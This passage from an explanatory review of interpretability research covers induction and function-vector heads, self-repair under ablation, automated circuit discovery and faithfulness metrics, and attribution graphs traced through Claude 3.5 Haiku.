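They then repeated the test for each kind of head, sparing the top 2% of heads of the other kind. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads then had little effect, but removing function-vector heads still did serious damage. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of head had similar effects. Zero ablation and replacing a head's output with another head's gave broadly the same results.

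Measured by token-loss difference, the order of the two kinds of head reversed in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap between them narrowed as models grew. Removing either kind had little effect in the smallest models.

### Heads that change role during training

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked the induction and function-vector scores across eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around update 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around update 16,000. Many heads that ended up as strong function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which then fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed from a function-vector head into an induction head.

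One explanation is that induction serves as a stepping stone to a more effective mechanism. Another is that these heads perform both functions, and their attention spreads out as they acquire the second, which lowers their induction scores. Yin and Steinhardt favour the stepping-stone account because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurt accuracy. But some function-vector heads never scored high on induction, so induction cannot be the only route to them. Models trained without a reward for copying also have function-vector heads, which supports the same conclusion.

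### Whether the two studies conflict

The two studies draw conflicting conclusions from compatible measurements. When no heads were exempt from removal, both found that removing heads with high induction scores hurts few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads. Crosbie and Shutova call induction heads a fundamental mechanism of in-context learning, while Yin and Steinhardt conclude that few-shot learning depends mainly on function-vector heads.

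Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons why their results differ from earlier work: earlier studies measured loss instead of accuracy, used small models, and ignored the overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads. Only the third reason applies to Crosbie and Shutova, who measured accuracy in models at least as large as any that Yin and Steinhardt used. Crosbie and Shutova did not compute function-vector scores, so some of the heads they removed may also have carried task information.

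The tasks may also explain part of the difference. In Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, the answer was one of a few labels that normally appeared among the examples, and the effect was strongest when those labels were arbitrary. Yin and Steinhardt averaged over a broader set, including tasks where copying helps little because the prompt does not normally contain the answer. A model could depend on induction heads to look up an arbitrary label such as "Foo" and on function-vector heads to produce a word's opposite.

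The exclusion test also can't show which role matters in heads that rank near the top on both scores, because both versions of the test leave those heads in place. Neither paper reports a direct comparison, which would remove induction heads from Llama-3-8B while keeping its function-vector heads, and then measure accuracy on the tasks with arbitrary labels.

### Predicting patterns within patterns

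In the simplest induction circuit, a head attends to every token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. This isn't enough to predict the next token when the current one has had several different successors and only the wider context shows which comes next. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) built such sequences from random tokens in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*.

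The input repeated several chunks in random sequence. Each chunk contained the same few tokens in a different fixed order. For example, the chunks might be "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a". The token after "c" is "a" in the second chunk but "b" in the third, so the model has to identify the current chunk to predict the next token. In a harder version, the chunks formed larger repeating groups.

Three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict both kinds of sequence from the prompt. Some of their induction heads, mostly in early layers, spread attention over all earlier successors. Others, in later layers, came to attend to successors from the right kind of chunk as the sequence went on, and Saanum and colleagues called these heads adaptive.

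Setting the output of every induction head to zero reduced the two smaller models to chance performance and made the largest much worse. Removing the same number of other heads did little harm. The next token in these sequences always appears earlier in the prompt, so the model can rely on copying, though it must choose which token to copy.

To find out how the adaptive heads choose, the researchers trained simple classifiers on each head's output to tell whether the current chunk was of the same type as the one before it. The classifiers were right more than 90% of the time for some heads, which the researchers called context-matching heads. One of them, in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, looked like an ordinary previous-token head.

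In the basic circuit, removing the previous-token head should stop the induction head from finding successors. But when Saanum and colleagues removed this previous-token head, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to successors, though it almost completely lost the ability to pick the successors from the right chunk.

They suggest that several heads that each look back one token can pass information forward in steps, so that one position holds a summary of several earlier tokens. The induction head could then match this longer context. This mechanism extends the toy circuit and agrees with the earlier finding that induction heads in a two-layer model sometimes matched up to three tokens.

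The researchers also tried 16 short passages in ordinary English, each in two orders. One mentioned San Antonio and San Francisco, then referred to the Alamo, which is in San Antonio, and ended with "San". Adaptive heads attended more to the correct continuation, while static heads showed no such preference. The researchers recorded attention but didn't remove any heads in this test, so it doesn't show that the model's answers depended on these heads. Saanum and colleagues also leave open whether the circuit can handle abstract rules, as opposed to repeated sequences.

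### When later components make up for a removed head

All these experiments infer a head's importance from the damage its removal causes. That damage can be smaller than the head's contribution because later parts of the model compensate for the loss, an effect called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when one attention layer was ablated, another compensated, even in models trained without dropout, a technique that disables random components during training and might have taught a model to cope with missing parts.

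Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. They compared two quantities. The direct effect is what a head itself adds to the correct token's logit through the residual stream. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the head's output is replaced:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

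Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the correct token's logit. When the head is ablated, later heads restore 1.5, so the logit falls by only 0.5. Self-repair is the actual change in the logit minus the change expected without compensation, or −0.5 − (−2.0) = 1.5. An estimate based only on the ablation would give the head a quarter of its normal contribution.

The same numbers can also arise because some neurons in later MLPs partly cancel what earlier components write. If they subtract 1.5 whenever the head adds 2.0, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit again falls by 0.5. In this case 0.5 is a fair measure of the head's net contribution, and the direct effect of 2.0 overstates it. Rushing and Nanda found that a small number of neurons often did much of the cancelling, but that these neurons differed between prompts.

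Some repair needs no response from any later head or MLP. Before the final logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor S that grows with the stream's length. Removing a head that pointed the same way as the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter. Dividing by the new, smaller factor S′ then enlarges everything that remains:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

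If the original logit was 20 and S/S′ is 1.02, removing the head that adds 2.0 changes the logit by 0.4 − 2.04 = −1.64, so rescaling alone restores 0.36. Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they called this a rough indication because the amount varied so much from token to token.

Ablating a head can change the final LayerNorm's scaling factor, and the ablation method affects this change. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda examined the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The scaling factor shrank on all of these tokens after zero ablation, on 99% after mean ablation and on 91% after resample ablation. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero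 ablation or holding the scaling factor fixed.

Self-repair was usually incomplete, so removing an important head still tended to have some effect. Self-repair normally makes losses smaller, so the large losses in Crosbie and Shutova's and Saanum and colleagues' experiments are hard to attribute to it. The small change that Yin and Steinhardt saw after removing induction heads is more ambiguous, because those heads may have been unimportant for the tasks, or other heads may have taken over.

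Rushing and Nanda remark that models do not seem to self-repair when induction heads or previous-token heads are removed, perhaps because models need these heads on almost any text. That would favour the view that the heads were unimportant for those tasks, but the remark is anecdotal, and they measured single logits rather than few-shot accuracy. The function-vector heads that Yin and Steinhardt left in place also had fairly high induction scores, so they could have done some of the copying that the removed heads would have done. Comparing their contributions before and after the removal would show whether they did.

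## Searching for whole circuits and testing whether they are right

Ablating a group of heads shows how much a model depends on them, but not where each head gets its information or which later components use its output. To find a circuit, researchers have to trace those connections, usually on one narrow task. One much-studied task is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that occurs only once.

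### Tracing a circuit back from the answer

Activation patching needs two prompts that differ only in the information the answer depends on. For this task, *Interpretability in the Wild* replaced the names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Ruth gave a drink to". The grammar stays the same, but no name repeats. The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The smallest GPT-2, which has 144 heads, had an average logit difference of 3.56 on 100,000 unaltered prompts and gave the correct name the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

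Researchers can copy an internal value from the corrupted run into the intact run to test whether the model needs the original, or copy an intact value into the corrupted run to test whether that value is enough to restore the answer. If replacing one head's output with its value from the corrupted run lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 2.0, the head accounts for 1.5 of the difference, directly or through later components.

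Path patching separates these possibilities by changing a head's output only where a chosen later component reads it. The GPT-2 researchers began with paths from each head to the logits. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 raised the logit difference most, and they attended mainly to "Mary". The researchers then patched the paths into those three heads' queries, found four heads that influence where they attend, and continued backwards. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups:

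| Group | Active at | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous-token heads | the word after the first "John" | store "John" there |
| Duplicate-token heads | the second "John" | attend to the first "John" and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | the second "John" | attend to the word after the first "John" and signal the repetition |
| S-inhibition heads | the last word | steer the name movers away from "John" |
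| Name movers | the last word | attend to "Mary" and copy it |
| Negative name movers | the last word | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | the last word | copy "Mary" if the name movers are removed |

At the second "John", the induction heads attend to "went", as the toy circuit would. But "went" is not the answer, and later heads unexpectedly use the induction heads' output to detect that "John" has occurred before and to locate that earlier occurrence. A prefix-matching score could identify the induction heads without showing how later heads use their output.

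The account covers only attention. The researchers left the MLPs intact. GPT-2 could still do the task when they removed any one MLP after the first layer, but not when they removed all of those MLPs together. They also tested whether the circuit was complete, meaning that it included every component the model uses for the task, and minimal, meaning that it included no unnecessary ones. The circuit failed the hardest of these tests. Completeness is difficult to establish partly because of self-repair, since the backup name movers do little until the ordinary ones are removed.

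### A two-head version of the task

A much smaller circuit can solve a simplified version of the task. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) describes toy models trained on sequences such as "John Mary John", placed between a start marker and an end marker, to give the name that was not repeated. A model with no attention layer guessed among all six names in its vocabulary. A model with one head narrowed the choice to the two names in the prompt, and a model with two heads in a single layer solved the task perfectly.

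The first head's output pointed roughly in the direction of both names added together, and the second head's in the direction of the correct name minus the incorrect one. In the ideal case the incorrect name cancels:

(correct + incorrect) + (correct − incorrect) = 2 × correct

Averaged over prompts, the second head attended more to the unrepeated name than to the first occurrence of the repeated one. Unlike GPT-2's circuit, it can't have detected the repetition beforehand, because in a one-layer model a name's attention score depends only on the name and its position. Changing the third name therefore rescales the attention on the first two but leaves the ratio between them unchanged. The repetition can affect the answer only through that rescaling and through what the heads carry over from the third name.

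The toy model with two layers of one head each did combine steps. When Adhikari removed the first layer's output from the second head's queries, the model lost nearly all its accuracy. Removing it from the values lowered accuracy by about 93%, and removing it from the keys lowered accuracy by about 27%.

The toy model has no MLPs, layer normalisation or induction heads. Its inputs all have the same length and format, and its heads have no other tasks to perform. Only 60 sequences are possible and every training batch contained all of them, so the model could not be tested on unseen sequences. The result shows that two heads are enough for this rigid format, but not that GPT-2 could handle ordinary sentences with fewer than 26.

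### Automating the search

Tracing connections by hand becomes impractical as models grow. If each attention head and MLP is a node, and an edge links each node to every later node that can receive its output, the smallest GPT-2 has 32,491 edges. Llama-3.2-1B has 386,713 (Wu and Barez, 2026, *Query Circuits*).

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), an algorithm that tests edges one at a time. According to the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), it starts at the output and works back towards the input. It replaces the value on each edge with the one from the corrupted run and measures how much the output probabilities change, usually by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. If the change is below a chosen threshold, ACDC keeps the replacement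 and drops the edge. The remaining edges form the circuit. ACDC recovered most of the circuits that researchers had previously found by hand.

Edge attribution patching is much cheaper because it estimates every edge's effect at once. It uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the logit difference changes when an internal value changes slightly:

estimated effect = (corrupted value − original value) · gradient

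*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives the total computation as two forward passes and one backward pass through the model, however many edges there are. ACDC needs at least one forward pass for every edge it tests.

Attribution patching saves computation by treating a curve as a straight line. Suppose moving an edge's value a fraction λ of the way from original to corrupted lowers the logit difference by 2λ − λ². Replacing the value completely (λ = 1) lowers it by 1, but the slope at λ = 0 is 2, so the linear estimate is twice the true effect. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that the estimates were typically around double the measured effects and correlated weakly with them (R² = 0.27). The method could still outperform ACDC, presumably because a search needs only a rough ranking of the edges.

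The integrated-gradients version, EAP-IG, reduces the error by averaging the gradient at m points between the corrupted and original inputs. In the example, one point gives an estimate of 2, four points give 1.25 and 20 points give 1.05. The real method moves the whole input rather than just one edge, so using more points does not guarantee the exact patching result.

Scores for single edges can also miss combined effects. If two edges carry the same information, each may score close to zero even though cutting both would stop the model from producing the answer.

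### What a faithfulness score measures

To test a circuit, researchers keep its edges intact and give all the others corrupted values. They then calculate how much of the model's performance survives:

faithfulness = (circuit − corrupted) / (full model − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 for the full model, −0.5 on the corrupted input and 3.1 for the circuit alone. Faithfulness is (3.1 + 0.5) / (3.5 + 0.5) = 0.90, so the circuit recovers 90% of the gap between the corrupted and full-model values.

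The score becomes unstable when that difference is small. On one multiple-choice question, Wu and Barez measured −0.04 for the full model, −0.16 for the corrupted input and 0.10 for the circuit, using differences in probability. The formula gives about 2.2, although the circuit favours the correct answer and the model does not. They proposed a measure that penalises deviation in either direction:

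1 − |full model − circuit| / |full model − corrupted|, with a minimum of 0

This measure gives 0 for the multiple-choice question and still gives 0.90 for the first example. By this measure, circuits with 1.3% of a model's edges recovered about 60% of its performance on single questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Wu and Barez had to search a set of candidate circuits for each question to find ones this small.

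Researchers testing a circuit must also decide which connections to leave intact. Many studies preserve every outgoing connection from the selected components, including those the search rejected. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared this practice with preserving only the selected connections. For one small circuit in Pythia 1.4B, accuracy was 85 percentage points higher when all outgoing connections were preserved. A high score on this looser test may therefore come from a much larger circuit than the one in the published diagram.

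### Larger models and longer training

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) applied patching to Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, to study how it produces the letter of a multiple-choice answer after identifying the correct answer text. Activation patching, attention patterns and calculations of each component's direct effect on the logits all still worked at this size. These methods identified a small set of heads and MLPs that produce the letter.

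The researchers could compress the queries, keys and values of the heads that select the correct letter into far fewer dimensions without hurting performance on ordinary questions. The compressed queries and keys partly represented an option's place in the list, such as "second item". But this only partly explained the heads' behaviour when the labels were random instead of A, B, C and D. The study located the heads but did not find the full rule they follow, and it did not examine how Chinchilla works out which answer is correct.

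A 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues tracked circuits for indirect object identification and for predicting the next item in a series during training. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, it covered Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of training. The algorithms stayed stable while the components implementing them changed, which fits the turnover Xu found among induction heads. However, the study compared whole heads, so it did not test whether differences in the connections mattered.

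### Whether a circuit belongs to its task

A circuit can be essential to a task only because the model needs it for everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the 10% of nodes with the highest scores. They defined the task's circuit as the nodes kept for at least half of the prompts.

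When the nodes were heads and whole MLPs, each task's circuit was consistent across prompts. With EAP-IG scores, it covered a median of 88.6% of the nodes selected for a single prompt. But removing a task's own circuit reduced its accuracy by only 0.7 points more, on average, than removing another task's circuit. When the nodes were individual MLP neurons, the circuit covered only 3.9% of the nodes selected for a single prompt, but removing it reduced accuracy by 29.4 points more than removing another task's circuit.

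In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were entire MLPs. An MLP can serve many purposes, so circuits may share one even when they use different computations inside it. The small gap in damage could also be partly a floor effect. If removing either circuit brings accuracy close to its minimum, the two accuracies can't differ much.

An earlier study found that the circuits for indirect object identification and for naming an object's colour shared 78% of their attention heads in GPT-2 Medium. Researchers had taken such overlap as a sign of a common algorithm. Li and Subramani's results suggest that it could instead reflect general-purpose components, although the overlap they found was mostly in MLPs and the earlier figure was for heads.

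The search method also affects the result. Li and Subramani measured overlap by the Jaccard index, the number of shared nodes divided by the number that appear in either circuit. For the same task, EAP-IG and another attribution method, relevance patching, found circuits with an average overlap of 0.23, lower than the 0.56 overlap between EAP-IG's circuits for different tasks.

### Different circuits with the same function

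Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether structural differences between circuits reflect different computations. In their task, a form of induction, the model read five random words, a target word and ten distractors, then saw the first five words again and had to produce the target. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a control sample. They ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

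Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In Pythia 1.4B, the Jaccard index was 0.385 within bands and 0.366 between bands, a statistically reliable difference. This initially suggested that the model might have some parts for rare words and others for common ones.

To check, the researchers added the edges found in only one condition to the core of edges found in all five. In Pythia 1.4B, the added edges helped almost equally with all words, raising accuracy by 0.756 on the words they came from and by 0.733 on the others. Within a single band, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three extractions, yet each circuit worked about as well on another extraction's data as on its own.

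In every model above 70 million parameters, edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the core and the full circuit. ACDC seems to choose among interchangeable routes, so a single run can't show which edges the computation requires. The study did not look for specialisation at particular token positions or in features within a component.

The shared core also resembled the induction circuit from toy models. In Pythia 1.4B, it included all 25 heads that attended to the token to be copied. The weights showed that such heads had stronger K-composition with earlier previous-token heads than other heads in the same layers did. This identifies the toy circuit's key connection in models with MLPs, though it is not the full reverse engineering that Olsson and colleagues were unable to achieve in such models.

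### Different mechanisms in the same circuit

The opposite error is also possible, because a single circuit can combine several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed prompts from two tasks in equal numbers and ran EAP-IG on the mixture. One pair of tasks was addition and entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then says what a given box contains. These are the faithfulness scores in Llama-3.1-8B for circuits with 5% of the edges:

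| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |

The mixed circuit appears to explain both tasks well, but neither single-task circuit works on the other task. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 15% appeared only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 28% in both. The mixed circuit combined two mechanisms, but this could not be detected from its score.

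Rai and colleagues then compared variants of the same task, such as indirect object identification with two people and with three. They tested 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit remained faithful on the other variant. In 86, only one circuit did, and in seven, neither did. For entity binding in Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

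This evidence is stronger than a difference in edges because it comes from testing what the circuits do. A circuit may still fail on a variant because it lacks a few necessary connections, even if the model uses the same algorithm. When only one circuit of a pair transfers, it may contain the other. Results were most uniform for completing a repeated sequence, the task closest to the toy induction circuit, where all nine pairs transferred in both directions.

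Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by their patterns of edge scores, then searching for a circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses about different mechanisms, which researchers still have to test.

### What separately trained models share

If many circuits can do the same job, the information they carry may be more stable than their wiring. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) looked for an algorithmic core, a small set of directions in a model's internal values that is both sufficient and necessary for a task. The method selects directions along which the values vary a lot and to which the output is sensitive. It then tests these directions by either keeping only them or removing them.

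Schiffman first trained three one-layer transformers on sequences from a process with four states and known transition probabilities. The models' weights were almost unrelated, but each model had a three-dimensional core within its 64-dimensional internal state. The cores pointed in nearly perpendicular directions but carried almost the same information, with correlations near 0.99 after alignment. The rule for moving from one step to the next within each core also matched the known process.

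For indirect object identification, Schiffman studied six models, from the smallest GPT-2 to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. A core at the last word alone was sufficient, but removing it left the behaviour largely intact. Schiffman therefore extracted a pair of cores, one at the repeated name, where GPT-2's circuit detects repetition, and one at the last word, where it copies the answer. The smallest pairs that were both sufficient and necessary had 16 to 143 dimensions in total.

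The score in these tests is 1 when the model reliably favours the correct name, 0.5 at chance and 0 when it reliably favours the wrong one. Keeping only the two cores gave a score above 0.99 on new sentences and names. Removing both gave 0.53 to 0.69, and reversing either core alone gave a score below 0.07.

Schiffman also fitted a linear rule that predicts how the second core responds when the first one changes. After two models were aligned, the first model's rule predicted 60% of the second model's response on average, compared with 77% for the second model's own rule and none for a rule with shuffled alignment. The models therefore seem to share some of the relation between the two steps. However, the cores don't show which heads and MLPs compute the information, and Schiffman acknowledges that sufficiency, necessity and control do not fully describe a mechanism.

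### Models with a known answer

Researchers can check a search method when they already know the circuit. Tracr, a compiler from DeepMind, converts a short program into transformer weights, so researchers know from the program what each component does. ACDC fully recovered the circuits of the toy models in its original evaluation when it replaced removed values with zeros. Zero is a natural "off" value in a compiled model, but often not in a trained one.

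InterpBench's models have more realistic weights than Tracr's because they learn by gradient descent. Additional training objectives make chosen components carry out chosen steps and keep the other components from interfering. But these objectives enforce a clean division of labour that ordinary language model training does not require.

Bayat Makou and colleagues checked their own finding in a similar way. They trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorised pairing, depending on a cue. Ablations in six of these models confirmed that copying and recall relied on different components, and the circuit search then found both structural and functional differences. The method can therefore detect a clear separation, though it might still miss a subtler one in Pythia.

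MIB, a mechanistic interpretability benchmark from 2025, compares circuit search methods on tasks such as indirect object identification, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, mostly in ordinary language models. The correct circuits in those models are unknown, so MIB scores methods by how closely their circuits of different sizes reproduce the full model's behaviour. A method could score well even if it merges two mechanisms or chooses arbitrarily among equivalent routes.

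There may be no single correct circuit to find. Méloux and colleagues (2025), whose work Bayat Makou and colleagues summarise, checked every candidate explanation in very small networks trained on logical functions. They found multiple circuits that reproduced the output without error, and the number of these circuits grew quickly with network size.

A method's ranking may not carry over to new tasks either. EAP-IG had the best average score on MIB. But on the repeated-word task, in Pythia models above 70 million parameters, its circuits recovered 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79% to 99%.

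## Tracing single answers through simplified copies of a model

Heads, MLPs and single neurons can each serve several unrelated purposes, so a circuit built from them can be accurate and still explain little. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) argued that heads and neurons are therefore poor building blocks for circuits, and built theirs from features instead.

Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. They then label each direction by reading the texts on which it is active.

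It is difficult to trace how one feature affects another through an MLP. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, pointed out that a feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so a circuit that runs through an MLP can become unmanageably large. A transcoder is trained to predict an MLP's output from its input using only a few active features at a time, so researchers can trace a smaller circuit through the transcoder instead of the MLP.

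### Building the replacement model

At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced all of a model's MLPs at once and kept its attention heads. Their cross-layer transcoder has features at every layer. Each feature reads the residual stream at its own layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} a^k

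Here x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a^ℓ lists how active the features are, and ŷ^ℓ estimates the MLP's output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the squared error of the estimate while penalising active features.

The researchers built replacement models for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024:

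| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features in the largest version | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average number active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |

When the replacement model runs by itself, its errors build up from layer to layer. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest predictions.

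A simplified copy that often gives a different answer from the original can't be used to explain the original's answer. So for each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues add error nodes, which supply the difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP's output. They also fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. This local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. These corrections guarantee the match, so it isn't evidence that the two models use the same mechanism.

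With these parts fixed, each feature's direct influence on another is a simple product:

influence of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The weight covers every route through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. A feature's input before the threshold is the sum of all the influences on it. If a "Texas" feature received 2.0 from "Dallas" features, 0.9 from "state" features and 0.6 from an error node, its input would be 3.5, with about a sixth of it unexplained.

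An attribution graph shows these influences for one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error nodes and the possible outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers remove the nodes and connections that contribute little to the answer. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and lowers the explained share of behaviour by 20%. They then manually group features with similar roles.

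Letting features write to many layers makes the graphs shorter but can hide real steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer gave a path through seven "Copenhagen" features in a row. The cross-layer version reduced these seven to features in layer 1. But the longer graph contained "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features that strengthened each other. If the same happens in the original model, the shorter graph misrepresents how the model works.

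### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of the prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, as a person probably would, or it could have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin.

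The attribution graph contained both a two-step route and a shortcut. In the two-step route, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features. Separately, features for the word "capital" activated a group that the researchers labelled "say a capital" because it makes the names of capitals more likely. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups then both activated "say Austin". The shortcut did not depend on the intermediate step.

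Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by intervening in Claude itself. They chose the labels and groups before measuring any effects. They inhibited a group by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activation, a stronger intervention than switching them off.

Inhibiting each group affected the part of the answer that the graph predicted. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly changed "Texas". When the researchers inhibited "say a capital", the model continued with something other than a capital.

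For a more demanding test, the researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the "California" features in the new graph. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not produce this answer, so the model must be able to look up a capital from an internal representation of the state. Swapping in places that are not US states also worked, but some of these swaps needed stronger activation.

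The swap does not measure how much of the ordinary answer comes through Texas and how much through the shortcut. Some of the agreement between the graph and the model's internal activity is automatic, because the method holds activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so direct effects before that layer have to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore gave most weight to changes in the model's final answer.

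Using graphs, Lindsey and colleagues also found that Claude can plan a rhyme before it starts writing a line. They had expected it to choose the rhyme only on reaching the end of the line. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break. Changing these features altered the final word of the next line, but only when the researchers made the change at the line break. They found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined.

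### How often the graphs help

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successful cases, which show that certain mechanisms exist in Claude but not how common they are. Even in these cases, the diagrams cover a small fraction of what the model does.

One reason is that error nodes influence other nodes, but the graph doesn't show what produces them. Ameisen and colleagues measured this gap with two scores. The completeness score is the share of input to important nodes that comes from features or tokens instead of errors. The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that they can trace all the way back to the prompt. An example graph for the 18-layer model scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. The replacement score is lower because the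 untraceable share grows with each step. If errors supply a fifth of the input at each of two steps, only 64% of the influence can be traced through both.

Tracing can leave much more of the model's computation unexplained when the prompt is unusual. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, Claude refused, but almost all the graph's nodes over the scrambled text were error nodes. The researchers could not trace how the model had recognised the request as harmful.

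Features can also be narrower than their labels suggest. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Grouping features by hand works around this, but it takes effort and makes it harder to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism. The graphs also leave out inactive features, even though a model may give an answer because something has suppressed the feature that would have prevented it.

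To test the replacement model more broadly, Ameisen and colleagues ablated features in the original model and compared the effects on later features with the graph's predictions, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes in both models and compared the results. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for nearby effects than for long chains, although the Dallas experiments confirmed a chain of several steps.

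### Why an induction head attends where it does

The first attribution graphs missed most of the induction circuit. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and it answered "Sally". The graph showed a direct connection from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but not why the model had attended to that word, because the method takes the attention weights as given. In toy-model terms, the graph covered the OV circuit and left out the QK circuit. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged that earlier methods could explain this case better.

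A few months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to attention scores. They used sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features, a constant bias and an error. Multiplying out the attention score then gives one term for each pair of features:

score from i to j = Σ_m Σ_n a_m a_n (v_mᵀ W_QK v_n) + terms with biases and errors

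Feature m is active at the current position and feature n at the attended position. Their activations are a_m and a_n, and their directions are v_m and v_n. Elhage and colleagues used the same expansion on the two-layer model, but with token embeddings instead of learned features. If the activations were 2 and 3 and the bracket came to 0.5, the pair would add 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score.

The researchers also had to find out which heads mattered for each connection in the graph. For a source feature s and a target feature t, they calculated each head's share as

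a_s a_t (v_tᵀ W_OV v_s) × attention weight

This would be impractical between distant layers, because the number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Kamath and colleagues therefore placed a sparse autoencoder at every layer and connected features only in neighbouring layers. But this makes effects through the MLPs nonlinear, so they may apply only to the prompt under study.

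This method recovered both steps of the induction circuit on the "Aunt Sally" prompt. At the first "Sally", a group of heads attended back to "Aunt". Their attention scores came mostly from "first name" features at "Sally" interacting with "title preceding a name" features at "Aunt". The heads then recorded at "Sally" that the previous word was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attended to "Sally", partly because it was a name and partly because its features marked it as the name of an aunt or uncle.

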